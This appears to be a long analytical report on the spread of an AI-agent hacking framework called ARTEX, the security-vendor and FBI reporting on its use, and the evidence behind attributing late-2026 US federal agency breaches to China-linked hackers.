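The withdrawal may have ended the original developer's improvements to ARTEX, but other people already had copies and kept them. ReversingLabs, a security company, examined 184 samples of the software and sorted them into 11 families, some with new names and some disguised as other programs. One programmer translated the software into English. There is also a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, whose seller the FBI did not name.

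On 5 November, Kate Lake of Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported 1,465 machines with an ARTEX console exposed online (Lake, 2026, *ARTEX*). The console is the web page from which an operator controls the agents. Many were exposed because early versions put the console on the open internet by default.

The count of 1,465 machines is a poor estimate of the number of attackers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* explained that about 650 of them belonged to two groups of identically configured servers, which left roughly 815 distinct installations. Censys stressed that some of those were not malicious. About a tenth of the 1,465 machines (155) also ran at least one other tool common in cyberattacks. This is a reason for suspicion but not proof, since penetration testers use some of the same tools. But the count leaves out every console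 behind a firewall, where a competent spy would presumably keep one. The FBI's higher figure of more than 1,600 also came from Censys and may reflect a later count.

At least one ready-made ARTEX package contained a backdoor that let outsiders control any computer running it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. People had downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and 62 installations visible online were running it in early November, YAC News reported. The alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor, but anyone who did could launch an attack from an ARTEX server without its owner's knowledge.

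### What CrowdStrike found

CrowdStrike's first report, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), covered thefts from financial institutions. The attacker got into a loan inquiry service at one bank and an employee mobile system at another. The FBI later said that about 67,000 people had personal information stolen in the South Korean attacks. CrowdStrike could study the operation partly because the attacker had left prompts, session histories and ARTEX settings in folders that anyone could open. According to TechRadar, researchers believed the attacker was Chinese and wanted money, and did not think a government was behind the thefts.

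Three weeks later, on 29 October, the company described a much larger spying campaign in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a China-linked group it has followed since 2021. Starting on 17 October, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations, and activity from one ARTEX controller reached at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents and 19 US organizations in industries such as defense, nuclear power and semiconductors.

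The number of victims is less clear than the number of targets. The Hacker News reported that CrowdStrike had confirmed later-stage activity at nine organizations, where the hackers installed a program that let them return and then searched for passwords and other machines. CrowdStrike also saw password guessing and scanning at at least 12 others. But Kapko's headline gave 140 compromised targets. That figure came from CrowdStrike's statement that it had confirmed a break-in, or had moderate confidence of one, at about 70% of the targets.

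Nine is the safer count of intrusions in which the hackers demonstrably did something after entering the network. The number of successful break-ins could be much higher, because a hacker can enter a network and do nothing further for weeks. But "about 140" includes both confirmed and probable cases, and Kapko's article doesn't give separate counts.

CrowdStrike has unusually direct evidence for the campaign because its staff watched activity from the controller, which at times exposed the hackers' tools, lists of targets and transcripts of the agents' work. Bot Mutiny reported that the recovered transcripts contained instructions in Chinese, marked as coming from a human and timestamped in China's time zone. In one intrusion, the planner agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that AI models read, which fits CrowdStrike's account of large-scale automation.

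The transcripts are good evidence that a Chinese speaker was directing the agents. A hacker could fake the language and the time zone, but would have to count on investigators finding a server that was only intermittently exposed. The transcripts are weaker evidence of who employed the operator. According to Bot Mutiny, neither CrowdStrike's report nor BleepingComputer's article about it cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

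### What Microsoft found

A week before CrowdStrike described Vapor Panda, Microsoft published *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). The report concerned Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese government. The group attacked ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. In a supply chain attack like this one, hackers break into a supplier to reach its customers.

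*Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reported that Storm-0940 had been breaching organizations with ARTEX since September, including some in government and defense. In several cases the hackers gained administrator-level control less than three hours after choosing a target. Most of their attempts failed, but Microsoft wrote that they had gained lasting access to the cloud systems of "many organizations". At its peak the campaign made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, according to TechRadar.

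Microsoft was well placed to see this because the hackers were attacking accounts on its own service, Microsoft 365. A company that runs a sign-in system can count failed attempts as well as successful ones, whereas a firm called in after a break-in usually sees only the victims. Microsoft's records would be better evidence of what the hackers did than of who they were. CrowdStrike considers Storm-0940's campaign separate from Vapor Panda's.

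Two North Korean hacking groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, had also started using ARTEX, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) covered both groups and came out on 29 October, the same day as CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda. Microsoft judged that people were still directing the North Korean operations. The most concrete evidence IntelFusions described was more than 100 files that Onyx Sleet had made to trick its targets, dozens of them within minutes. The files are good evidence that the group used AI, but they don't show that it used ARTEX.

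On 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) added two Chinese state-backed groups, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, to the list of ARTEX users. US agencies believe that Salt Typhoon, the best-known group on the list, broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, and it allegedly gained access to communications from Donald Trump's and JD Vance's phones. Microsoft published its report hours after the first news of the CIA breach, so readers could easily have connected the two, but Greig's account of the report doesn't mention any evidence that Salt Typhoon was behind the breach.

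CrowdStrike and Microsoft both sell security products, and reports of fast, frightening attacks help to sell them. According to CrowdStrike, Vapor Panda's operators told their agents to look for computers without Falcon, CrowdStrike's own security software. This may well be true, and the FBI included it in its alert, but it also promotes Falcon. Commercial interest probably affects what the companies emphasize more than whether the intrusions they report are real. Competing firms have separately described attacks with ARTEX, so it is very unlikely that any one of them invented the threat.

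### The FBI's alert

In its 13 November alert, the FBI described how ARTEX works, listed signs of an attack and recommended defenses. It warned that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once.

YAC News pointed out that most of the alert's details about particular attacks came from companies. For example, the warning that some intrusions had taken under three hours came from Microsoft's work on Storm-0940. The FBI took these findings seriously enough to repeat them, but the alert shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

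One of its most striking numbers is also described in two ways. In the alert on the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center website, the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts belonging to organizations. In the text that Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted on 19 November, it resulted in "attempted sign-ins" to that many accounts, which is much less serious. The second wording is probably right, because it fits Microsoft's finding that most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, and YAC News gave the same account later in the month.

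### Who else could have used it

Security companies have caught both groups that steal secrets for governments and groups that steal money using ARTEX. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a criminal group, Storm-3358, that began using the tool in October. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found several China-linked groups using it to steal passwords and keys for AI services. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the AI models that searched for more.

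| User | Who they appear to be | Use of ARTEX | Made public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified attacker | Chinese criminal | Stole data from South Korean financial institutions | 7 October | TechRadar |
| Storm-0940 | Group aligned with the Chinese government | Attacked ConnectWise and many other organizations | 21 October | Greig |
| Vapor Panda | China-linked spies | Targeted more than 200 organizations | 29 October | The Hacker News |
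| Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet | North Korean groups | Added it to their existing methods | 29 October | IntelFusions |
| Storm-3358 | Criminals | Targeted financial companies | 6 November | Microsoft |
| Several unnamed groups | China-linked | Stole access to AI models | 13 November | Greig |
| "ARTEX-Harvester" | Unidentified operator | Activity at more than a dozen organizations | 23 November | McCarthy and Ramati |
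| Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon | Chinese state-backed groups | Scanned networks and attacked passwords and web applications | 25 November | Greig |

McCarthy and Ramati, who work for the cloud security company Wiz, warned that attacks attributed to ARTEX come from "multiple unrelated operators" and do not form a single campaign. Two agencies that found ARTEX in their systems in the same week could therefore have had different intruders.

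Investigators also have to confirm that the tool was ARTEX. Hackers use several other frameworks with a similar design, and Censys found at least 70 machines running ARTEX alongside one of them, CyberStrikeAI. A burst of requests at machine speed could come from any of these tools. Traces specific to ARTEX would be stronger evidence, although people who modify the code can remove or change them.

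Chinese text in the software's files could come from its developer rather than the hackers, and a hacker anywhere might choose DeepSeek because it is cheap. Most of the ARTEX users named so far have ties to China, so finding the tool should make it somewhat more likely that a Chinese group was responsible. But these are only the users that security companies have managed to identify.

The tool may be more helpful for dating an intrusion. Hackers are very unlikely to have used the public version before 26 July, though they could have entered a network earlier by other means and used ARTEX later. To identify the hackers, investigators would want the kind of material that CrowdStrike recovered, especially instructions typed by a person. The company that supplied the AI model might also know who paid for it, unless the hackers used stolen keys.

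## Which incidents were tied to AI and to China, and on what evidence

By 4 December, US officials speaking anonymously to The New York Times had connected three of the four November break-ins to China-linked hackers using ARTEX. They were more confident about the intelligence system than about the FBI's crime database or the Agriculture Department. As of that evening, neither those agencies nor ODNI had publicly said who was responsible, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026).

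### Ten days of growing confidence

The first reported link to China came on 24 November, when two people familiar with the breach of the intelligence system told The New York Times that early signs, including the use of ARTEX, pointed to China. At that point, nobody was publicly blaming China for the break-ins at the FBI and the Agriculture Department.

The next official statement about such tools was CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November. CISA wrote that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving AI attack tools at civilian federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It listed ARTEX and four similar tools but named no victims and no country. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected, Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’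 AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.

Civilian agencies include the Agriculture Department, the Treasury and the Justice Department, to which the FBI belongs. The alert could therefore refer to ARTEX at any of them, but CISA could equally have meant other agencies or other tools. The alert also did not distinguish failed attempts from successful break-ins, as Reyes (2026) pointed out in *FBI warns autonomous AI frameworks target government*.

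On 4 December, The New York Times reported that officials had become "more confident" about China's involvement. Inquisitr paraphrased the officials as "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had broken into the intelligence system. The claim about the other two breaches was weaker. Constantin wrote that "some officials and experts" thought China-linked hackers using ARTEX had likely hit NCIC and the Agriculture Department as well. The experts presumably work outside the government and may know ARTEX well without having seen anything from the FBI's servers.

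These phrases are hard to turn into numbers. "More confident" only compares December with November, so an official who at first thought China was slightly more likely than not to be responsible could have become more confident and still had serious doubts. In written assessments, American intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55% to 80%. If the officials were using that scale when they talked to reporters, which they may not have been, they were allowing for up to a 45% chance that someone else had broken into NCIC.

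Much of the secondhand coverage left out these differences. IANS applied "more confident" to all three breaches. Reuters wrote that the hackers were "suspected", but AsiaOne ran the Reuters article under a headline that stated their role as fact. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, an earlier version of the Reuters article, called the systems classified in its headline. The intelligence system is not classified, and police officers without a security clearance use NCIC every day. Reuters also said in that version that it could not independently verify The New York Times's report.

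The FBI published another warning on 5 December, a day after the news about NCIC. According to Reyes, it covered AI attack tools in general and added law enforcement to the list of sectors under attack. Despite the timing, the addition doesn't necessarily confirm the NCIC news, because the FBI named no victims and could have meant any of the roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States.

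### The claims about each incident

| Incident | Intrusion or outage | AI tool | China link | Who says so | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSANet | Outage | None reported | None reported | Nobody | None stated |
| Agriculture Department | Intrusion | ARTEX | China-linked hackers | Some unnamed officials and experts, in The New York Times (Constantin) | Likely |
| NCIC | Intrusion | ARTEX | China-linked hackers | Some unnamed officials and experts, in The New York Times (Constantin) | Likely |
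| Intelligence system used by the CIA | Intrusion | ARTEX | China-linked hackers | Unnamed US officials, in The New York Times (Inquisitr) | Quite confident |
| FinCEN | Intrusion | None reported | None reported | Nobody | None stated |

No public evidence links the NSA's outage to an intruder, but someone did break into FinCEN, a Treasury bureau. Greig listed the Treasury among departments that had recently disclosed breaches, but did not report who was responsible or which tool they had used. Investigators may have found no sign of ARTEX at FinCEN, or the officials who spoke to The New York Times may not have known about the case, which FinCEN had disclosed only ten days before.

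### What the officials relied on

According to YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026), the officials cited as evidence ARTEX, other technical traces the intruders left, and which agencies they targeted. YAC News is a small outlet that was summarizing The New York Times, but its summary is more specific than most.

#### The tool

The New York Post treated ARTEX's presence in all three attacks as a major sign of Chinese involvement, Inquisitr reported. But the tool is evidence of Chinese involvement only to the extent that China-linked hackers use it more than others do, and by November many people had it. Reyes cited internet scans between 1 June and 24 November that found 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the original code.

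That figure is a cumulative count of consoles seen over several months, so it isn't comparable with Censys's early-November count. Both counts include legitimate testers. Still, the cumulative figure suggests that most of the spread happened in the weeks just before the federal breaches came to light. One of the criminal gangs known to use the tool is based in Cambodia, according to YAC News.

ARTEX may be more useful for connecting the breaches to one another. If the same hackers entered all three systems, evidence of their identity from one breach would apply to the others. To show this, investigators would need more than the same program, such as the same unusual code modification, the same control server, or the same odd account name on two agencies' machines. Officials have not said publicly whether they found such a match.

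#### The targets

The choice of target is stronger evidence of spying in some of the breaches than in others. A criminal could sell warrant records or try to divert farm payments, but would find it much harder to make money from a CIA analyst's searches. This may be why officials were most certain about the intelligence system. However, Russia, Iran and North Korea would also want to know what American analysts are looking for, so the target suggests a spy service more strongly than it suggests China.

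Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told The New York Times that China's security services have long target lists that include well-defended agencies. He added that they are "often some of the first hackers" to adopt a better tool, as Constantin reported. These habits make China a reasonable suspect, but Cary was describing past behavior rather than evidence he had seen from the breached systems.

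It is also possible that nobody chose these targets. US officials have described Chinese companies that find an unknown flaw in widely used software, break into many organizations at once, and sell the access to government customers and other security firms. An FBI official quoted in the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, said this made it hard to tell China's key targets from organizations caught up by accident. If a contractor's AI agents got into the Agriculture Department that way, officials might never have picked the farmer payment system as a target.

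#### The number of break-ins

YAC News reported that officials and researchers told The New York Times it was unusual for Chinese operators to succeed at so many break-ins at once. The officials thought AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. That is plausible because the China-linked group Vapor Panda had pursued many targets with the same tool in October.

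But a pattern unusual for the suspect is also a reason to consider other suspects. Two or three unrelated groups could have been using the same popular tool in the same weeks. Choosing between these explanations would take forensic evidence, which officials have described less than any other part of the case.

### SpyCloud's rented server

The most concrete evidence from a named organization came from SpyCloud, a Texas security company, which gave The New York Times research based on a server the hackers appeared to be renting. YAC News reported that activity on the server matched working hours in China, and Constantin wrote that SpyCloud stated its conclusion with high confidence.

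SpyCloud had earlier examined samples of leaked data from VenusTech, a large Chinese security vendor with government clients, to learn how China's hacking contractors do business.

In April 2026 the security company Group-IB found an exposed folder on an Alibaba Cloud server that a China-linked operator had set up. The folder contained the operator's past commands, hacking tools, ready-made phishing packages and the locations of back doors on victims' machines. Group-IB used this material to uncover simultaneous intrusions at a Vietnamese public hospital, Malaysia's foreign ministry and several educational institutions in Hong Kong. If an operator's server held commands used against a US agency, or files stolen from one, that would tie the operator to the breach far more firmly than the name of a hacking tool could.

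A rented server's address alone is weaker evidence, because hosting companies serve many customers and some do little to vet them. Researchers at the security firm Halcyon found that one obscure provider, Cloudzy, had supplied at least 17 state-sponsored hacking groups, according to iTnews' *Cloud company assisted 17 different government hacking groups*. Payment records could distinguish one customer from another if the hackers used a real account.

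Working hours are also limited evidence of a hacker's location. China shares its single time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Western Australia. A hacker elsewhere could work at night to mislead investigators, although keeping that up for weeks would be tiring.

ARTEX complicates this kind of analysis because its agents can keep attacking after the operator has stopped work. The times when a person logged in to the console or typed an instruction would be more informative than the times of the attacks. If the attacks still stopped every evening, that would suggest someone was supervising the agents closely, but it wouldn't show who paid that person.

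SpyCloud's high confidence and the officials' more cautious "likely" can both be justified. To link the server to the NCIC breach, investigators have to show that the people using the server also broke into the database. SpyCloud could be nearly certain about its own findings while the FBI remained unsure about that link.

### What would identify the hackers

Investigators would want clues like the Chinese-language instructions that CrowdStrike recovered from Vapor Panda and the identities of the group's victims. Bot Mutiny listed some of the victims, including the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and an interior ministry in the Middle East. Those targets make the group look like a spying operation, whatever language its members use.

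Language alone is poor evidence that a hacker works for the Chinese state. The security company Hunt.io, in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), described an operator who attacked Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party. Both would interest Chinese intelligence. But the operator also attacked government and education systems in mainland China, and the most extensive break-in was at a district government in Beijing. A hacker working for the Chinese state would not normally do that, so this one was probably freelance or criminal, at least some of the time.

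Investigators could also identify the intruders by matching the servers and code from a federal breach to a group that researchers already follow, but no official has publicly claimed such a match. Microsoft had tied the ConnectWise attacks to Storm-0940 in October, as Arghire (2026) reported in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*. Pavithran, in *US agency breaches raise alarm*, cautioned that Microsoft's findings did not establish that the same group had broken into the American agencies, and that the FBI's November alert did not connect ARTEX to those breaches.

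None of this would prove that the Chinese government ordered the intrusions. The best evidence of that would be intercepted communications, such as a message in which an intelligence officer assigns a target or a contractor asks to be paid for the results. Collecting such messages is part of the NSA's job, but it would have good reason to keep them secret, because the senders would change their methods once they knew someone was reading.

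Officials mentioned three kinds of evidence: the name of a tool, a list of victims and the hours when someone was active on a server. They did not explicitly mention intercepts, either because the government has none or because officials chose not to reveal them. The private case against China may therefore be stronger than the public one, but outsiders cannot tell how much stronger.

The officials also did not specify whether the "China-affiliated" hackers worked for the Ministry of State Security (the main civilian intelligence service), the People's Liberation Army or a private contractor, YAC News noted. More than one may have been involved. In August, the Justice Department said a company called Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology had run hacking platforms for both the ministry and the military since at least 2018.

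### China's response and the remaining doubts

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese Embassy in Washington, told The New York Times that Beijing opposed politically motivated disinformation and "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China". He called on countries to write new rules on AI and cybersecurity together. IANS reported that the embassy had not posted a separate statement on its website by Friday evening.

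News outlets fairly described this as a denial. In the words they quoted, China rejected the accusation in general terms and didn't address ARTEX, the server or any of the three agencies. China would probably have said much the same whether or not its hackers were involved, so the statement is weak evidence either way.

The doubts The New York Times reported were mostly about how serious the breaches were. According to IANS, it was unclear whether the hackers had gone beyond the opportunistic probing seen in earlier Chinese efforts. Pavithran wrote that investigators had also not established whether the hackers obtained particularly sensitive information. The answers matter for attribution too, because a carefully chosen set of stolen files could reveal what the intruders wanted and for whom. Investigators would have much less evidence if an automated tool had only looked around briefly.

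### The signed advisory of 8 October

Two months earlier, the US government had publicly accused a different set of China-linked hackers. Ten agencies from seven countries signed the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026): the FBI, CISA and the NSA for the United States, and others from Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Spain.

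The signatories described Integrity Technology Group as a company based in China with links to its government. They wrote that it "enables" hackers who steal data from organizations around the world, including US government bodies and law enforcement. The evidence came from several FBI investigations. The hackers used a scanning program called MicroScan to find weak points and tried common passwords on Microsoft email servers. They also exploited old flaws, including some that researchers had catalogued as early as 2014.

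The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (2026) adds that the scanner had more than 1,300 scripts and that the hackers ran a website where other people could read the stolen emails. The website is unusually good evidence that the hackers were running a business, because hackers who spied only for themselves wouldn't need to give outsiders a login.

Nearly 40 of the advisory's 58 pages list technical traces of the attacks. Companies can search their own records for these traces, independent researchers can check whether any belong to someone else, and Integrity Technology Group can dispute specific claims. None of this is possible with the December statements, because officials have published no technical details from the three breaches and nobody has put a name to the accusation.

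The comparison is a little unfair to the officials who spoke in December, because the October advisory drew on multiple investigations, while the November breaches had been public for only a week or two. Investigators who were still watching the hackers would also not want to publish what they knew. Readers also have to take on trust the advisory's important claim that the company has "links" to the government, because technical traces of what the hackers did can't show what those links consist of.

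An agency's signature on an advisory doesn't guarantee its accuracy either. On 26 August, the FBI, the NSA and the military's Cyber National Mission Force signed another advisory, the FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The same day, Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026) reported that, according to the FBI, hackers tied to a private Chinese company had gained access to the Federal Reserve and the Senate, among other bodies. According to YAC News, the Justice Department later corrected its own announcement about the Nanjing contractor, explaining that the contractor's tools had targeted both institutions but had not breached them.

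That was an embarrassing mistake about the difference between an attempt and a break-in, which CISA's November alert also left open. But the department had made a specific claim under its own name, so it had something to correct. If the unnamed officials turn out to be wrong about the Agriculture Department, no agency will have to issue a correction.

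## How officials described the pattern, and how that changed

In mid-November, senior Trump administration officials described the previous week's failures as unrelated accidents. By 4 December, unnamed officials were describing a series of break-ins that AI had probably sped up. The two descriptions could both be true, because the first covered the outages of 12 to 17 November and the second covered intrusions that the public began to hear about on 19 November. The administration did little to help people distinguish the two sets of events.

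### "Zero evidence"

Chiacu, Alper and Stone (2026), in *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, counted a technology failure on every weekday from Thursday 12 November to Tuesday 17 November. On that Tuesday, while traveling with the president in Asia, Secretary of State and national security adviser Marco Rubio told reporters that the government had "zero evidence" that hackers, criminals or another country had caused any of the failures, Tucker and Toropin reported. He called the events "distinct" and said they had different causes, but conceded that it was "unsettling" to see such reports day after day.

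NSANet and several Apple services had failed that same day, so investigators had only a few hours to examine the latest cases. Rubio probably reported accurately what he had been told, but "zero evidence" would also have been accurate if nobody had yet investigated thoroughly.

In addition to his denial, Clayton told CNBC on Tuesday that many organizations were patching and upgrading old systems at about the same time, and that this was bound to cause some failures. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat with no obvious reason to protect the administration, gave much the same explanation.

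### The hearing of 18 November

The House Homeland Security Committee's Wednesday hearing was its annual session on national security threats and was not called because of the outages. The official notice, *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland*, listed Mullin and Raia as witnesses but not Clayton, who may have been added late. Clayton gave the fullest explanation of the three.

Clayton said in his opening statement that "after a great deal of digital diligence" the government believed the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). He limited this to "what we know today". In his next sentence, he said the outages were "not a coordinated or state sponsored attack" (Associated Press, 2026, *Takeaways from Mullin's House testimony on cyber outages*).

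Raia told the committee that FBI cyber teams had worked on the cases "from day one" and had found no sign of malicious activity in any of them, Matishak reported. He said the bureau would keep investigating until it was "120 percent sure". Mullin said he was 98% confident but did not explain the figure. Days earlier, he had suggested on television that AI might be to blame for the ground stop.

The White House published *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) at 10:43 a.m., less than an hour after the scheduled start and before the questioning had finished. The release relied on statements by Clayton and Rubio. Its full title and summary line limited the claim to the recent tech outages, so it did not rule out intrusions elsewhere in the government.

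Mullin called it "a great success" that pilots and controllers had landed more than 4,000 planes during the ground stop without an accident. Democrats focused instead on his flight to Louisiana for a college football game on Saturday, when thousands of travelers were still stuck at airports. Mullin answered that the airspace had reopened by then and that canceling the trip could have sent a confusing message.

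### Whether the testimony was wrong

Nothing published since has contradicted the three witnesses' accounts of the outages. The NSA's failure still looks like the result of a patch that went wrong. It is harder to tell whether the witnesses left out something they knew.

Security staff at the Agriculture Department had found an intrusion by Monday 16 November, two days before the hearing. Under longstanding federal guidelines, civilian agencies are supposed to report a confirmed intrusion to CISA within an hour. CISA is part of Mullin's department, so somebody who worked for him should have known about it when he testified. He may not have been told, and no report says that he was.

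If any of the witnesses did know, their answers would still have been accurate about Microsoft, the airports and the banks, but incomplete in a way the committee would surely have minded at a hearing about threats to the country. A witness could defend the omission by saying that investigators were still watching the intruder, and could have offered to brief members in private.

The other intrusions are less of a problem for the testimony. The only reported dates for them come from unnamed sources and fall on the day after the hearing. The hackers could have entered any of these systems earlier without the witnesses knowing.

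Clayton told the committee that what the government had seen "over the last ten days" was "not an orchestrated attack by a foreign malign actor", as Matishak quoted him. Taken literally, this covers everything the government had seen since about 8 November, including whatever was happening at the Agriculture Department, where officials later suspected China-linked hackers. Clayton was answering concerns about the outages, so it is fairer to read him as referring only to them, but he did not state that limit.

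### What Clayton said once the breaches were public

By Sunday 22 November, the press had reported the break-ins at the Agriculture Department and the FBI. Clayton appeared on three television programs that morning. The fullest record is ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 11-22-26* (2026), in which interviewer Jonathan Karl raised the FBI's database first.

Clayton described the breach as part of a long-running problem. He said that the FBI had received about 750,000 reports of cyber incidents in 2020 and that the number was now more than a million. These figures resemble the annual totals of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which include scams, extortion and phishing messages as well as break-ins, so they are a poor measure of how often hackers get into federal databases. Two days later Patel said that intrusions were down, citing the FBI's caseload. The two men were counting different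 things and may both have been right, but the public still had no clear answer on whether the problem was growing.

Karl then made a distinction that officials had not, suggesting that the earlier failures were technical glitches and that the FBI's case was different. He asked who was behind the hack at the Agriculture Department. Clayton declined to give specifics, then said the incidents "during the course of this week" were neither coordinated nor state sponsored.

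Clayton almost certainly meant only the outages in that answer, because his next sentence described "delays, outages and the like resulting from upgrades". But the answer could easily have sounded like a statement about the hack, since it came straight after a question about one. He did not blame a foreign government for the break-ins or rule one out. By Tuesday, The New York Times was citing sources who said that early signs in one of the cases pointed to China.

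He had also become more certain about the outages. On Wednesday he had spoken of what the government knew "today", but on Sunday he dropped that qualifier and said "we know". Four more days of investigation could justify the change, although he mentioned no new findings.

On CNN the same morning, he warned Americans to expect more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" as organizations modernized their systems (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). On Fox News he said AI was giving malicious actors more powerful tools. He thus acknowledged the general danger from hackers, but avoided saying whether the two breaches were examples of it.

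Clayton also promised Karl that the government would gather the facts and share them, as he said it had done for the outages. By 5 December the agencies had shared very little about the breaches, with FinCEN's notice the main exception.

### The later description

The tone had begun to change by 24 November. Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026), which summarized The New York Times's first report on the intelligence system, said the series of attacks on government agencies was worrying US intelligence officials. CISA's 30 November alert about AI attack tools was the closest any agency came to describing a pattern on the record.

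Unnamed officials gave the clearest description of the pattern in The New York Times's report of 4 December. According to Constantin's summary, they said AI had most likely allowed the hackers to carry out several intrusions in quick succession.

| Date | Speaker | Events | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | Rubio | Outages | "Zero evidence" of hackers or a foreign state | Tucker and Toropin |
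| 18 November | Clayton, Mullin and Raia | Outages | Unconnected, and not the result of a cyberattack | Associated Press |
| 22 November | Clayton | Outages | Not coordinated and not state sponsored | ABC News |
| 22 November | Clayton | Breaches at the FBI and the Agriculture Department | No specifics | ABC News |
| 30 November | CISA | Unidentified incidents at federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure operators | "Numerous incidents" involved AI attack tools | CISA |
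| 4 December | Unnamed officials | Several breaches of government systems | AI most likely let the hackers carry them out in quick succession | Constantin |

The officials' explanation is plausible, since ARTEX lets a few people attack many targets at once. But it depends on the intrusions having happened close together, and only one of them has a publicly reported date with any support. Agencies certainly found the intruders in quick succession, and reporters learned of the incidents in quick succession too, but the intrusions themselves may have been further apart.

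An FBI alert may also explain the timing. On 13 November the FBI told organizations what signs of ARTEX to look for, and the Agriculture Department's security center had found its intruder by the following Monday. If other agencies searched their systems after reading the same alert, they could have discovered break-ins from different months within days of each other. The officials may have seen evidence of when the break-ins happened that rules this out, but they did not describe it.

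Officials and cybersecurity specialists largely saw the breaches as a precursor of a fast-growing threat, with AI strengthening both petty criminals and intelligence services, according to the same ANI report, *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026). They expected more break-ins, whereas Clayton had told people on CNN to expect more interruptions from upgrades. Both seem likely, because the large number of newly found software flaws gives technicians more to patch and hackers more to exploit. Neither forecast included a number or a date, so it will be hard to show later that either was wrong.

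By 5 December, no named official had publicly called the intrusions a single campaign. Unnamed officials came close by calling them "China-linked", but that term could cover more than one group. No named official has revised the statements of 17 and 18 November. The administration could reasonably argue that those statements need no correction because they concerned the outages, but it has not argued this publicly, and doing so would mean discussing the intrusions.

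### The removal of the national cyber director

On Thursday 19 November, the day after the hearing, Axios reported that Sean Cairncross was leaving as national cyber director. The White House confirmed it that evening, but people close to the decision disagreed about what had happened.

Two sources told Axios that Sean Cairncross's departure as national cyber director was amicable. Hanson's *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (2026) reports that two White House officials told Axios that Stephen Miller, the president's chief of staff, had pushed Cairncross out. One of them said Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job". ABC News' *White House replaces national cyber director amid widespread tech outages* (2026) quotes a source close to the White House using the word "fired". Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026) reports that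 a White House official told The Hill the administration had let him go with Trump's support.

Most of these accounts suggest that Cairncross was dismissed. The "amicable" version is largely consistent with that, because someone who is dismissed may still leave quietly. The reason is less clear. Cairncross, a former Republican National Committee executive, had no formal cybersecurity experience, but Trump knew that when he nominated him, and so did the Senate when it confirmed him in 2025. His credentials therefore don't explain why he had to leave that week.

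The Senate calendar explains the timing better. Democrats won control of the chamber on 3 November, and from January every Trump nominee will need some of their votes. Two sources told Axios that the White House wanted time to get a successor confirmed before then. The outages may have sped up the decision, and Xinhua linked the dismissal to criticism over them. The intrusions are a less likely cause because the public learned of the first one only on the day of the dismissal. The White House may have known sooner, however.

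Cairncross's main public legacy was the national cyber strategy, a seven-page document from March in which the administration promised to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems" (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). By the end of November, four federal breaches had become public. It would be unfair to blame the director's small office for them, because it coordinates policy and does not run other agencies' networks.

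#### Davies and Clayton

Trump first made Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, the acting director. Within four days he had decided instead that Davies would be the nominee for the permanent job and Clayton would run the office until the Senate voted. Clayton confirmed the arrangement in a statement to Axios, and a White House official confirmed it to Starks (2026), in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*. Starks explained that a nominee for a post cannot also be its acting holder. Davies therefore became a senior adviser in the office.

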